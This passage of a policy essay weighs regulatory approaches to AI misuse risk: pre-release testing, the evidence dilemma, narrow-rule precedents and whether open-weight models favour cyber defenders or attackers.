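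The warning also has to be recognisable, and police may never learn that a poisoner used a model that ran on a private computer. A ban after the first attack would come too late to contain the model the attacker used, or any better one published since. Alexander's approach is safest for harms that grow gradually, like routine hacking, and riskiest for biology.

People who want testing before release, as Amodei does, accept that it will sometimes hold back a harmless model. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, serious harm may come first. Testing for a few specific dangers reduces the downside of acting early because most models would pass.

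Kapoor and Narayanan worry that such powers would keep growing, and they cite an early attempt to control dangerous information on the internet. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a narrower law that applies only to people who knowingly aid a crime. The precedent supports their preference for narrow rules, although bomb-making instructions are less useful to an attacker than a model that can answer questions and correct mistakes.

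### Whether open models favour defenders

Many supporters of open-weight models, including the companies that signed July's industry letter, argue that the models help defenders at least as much as attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan point to a good precedent in software security, programs called fuzzers that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers have long found flaws faster than any human could, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools because a company can test its own code thoroughly before an attacker sees it.

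Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, also defends open-weight models as a balance in this contest. Earlier in October he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month without an obvious catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reported similar doubts in June. A wave of serious flaws and break-ins, which some people called "Black October", then followed Lambert's claim. He largely stood by his view but said he was nervous, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how companies maintain software.

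The lack of a catastrophe is reasonable evidence against predictions that GLM-5.3 would quickly cripple the internet, but much weaker evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If a model created a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, the chance of seeing none in the first two months would still be 96 percent.

Attackers have an advantage because they need only one success, as Zhang notes, and early polling of experts suggested that AI may favour them, at least in the short term. The balance probably differs between targets. A large software company can use a new model to find and fix its flaws within days, while a hospital with old machines and no security staff gains little from the same model. Defenders whom a developer trusts can also get better closed models, so open-weight models matter most to defenders whom developers turn away or never consider, such as small companies and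 foreign researchers.

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the United States develop safer open-weight models instead of banning them. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose models met standards for performance and safety, and would share its methods with China. This could improve the models that businesses and casual users choose. But a group planning an attack will look for the most capable model it can alter. The plan would protect against such groups only if nearly all developers of capable models adopted the same methods and those methods withstood retraining.
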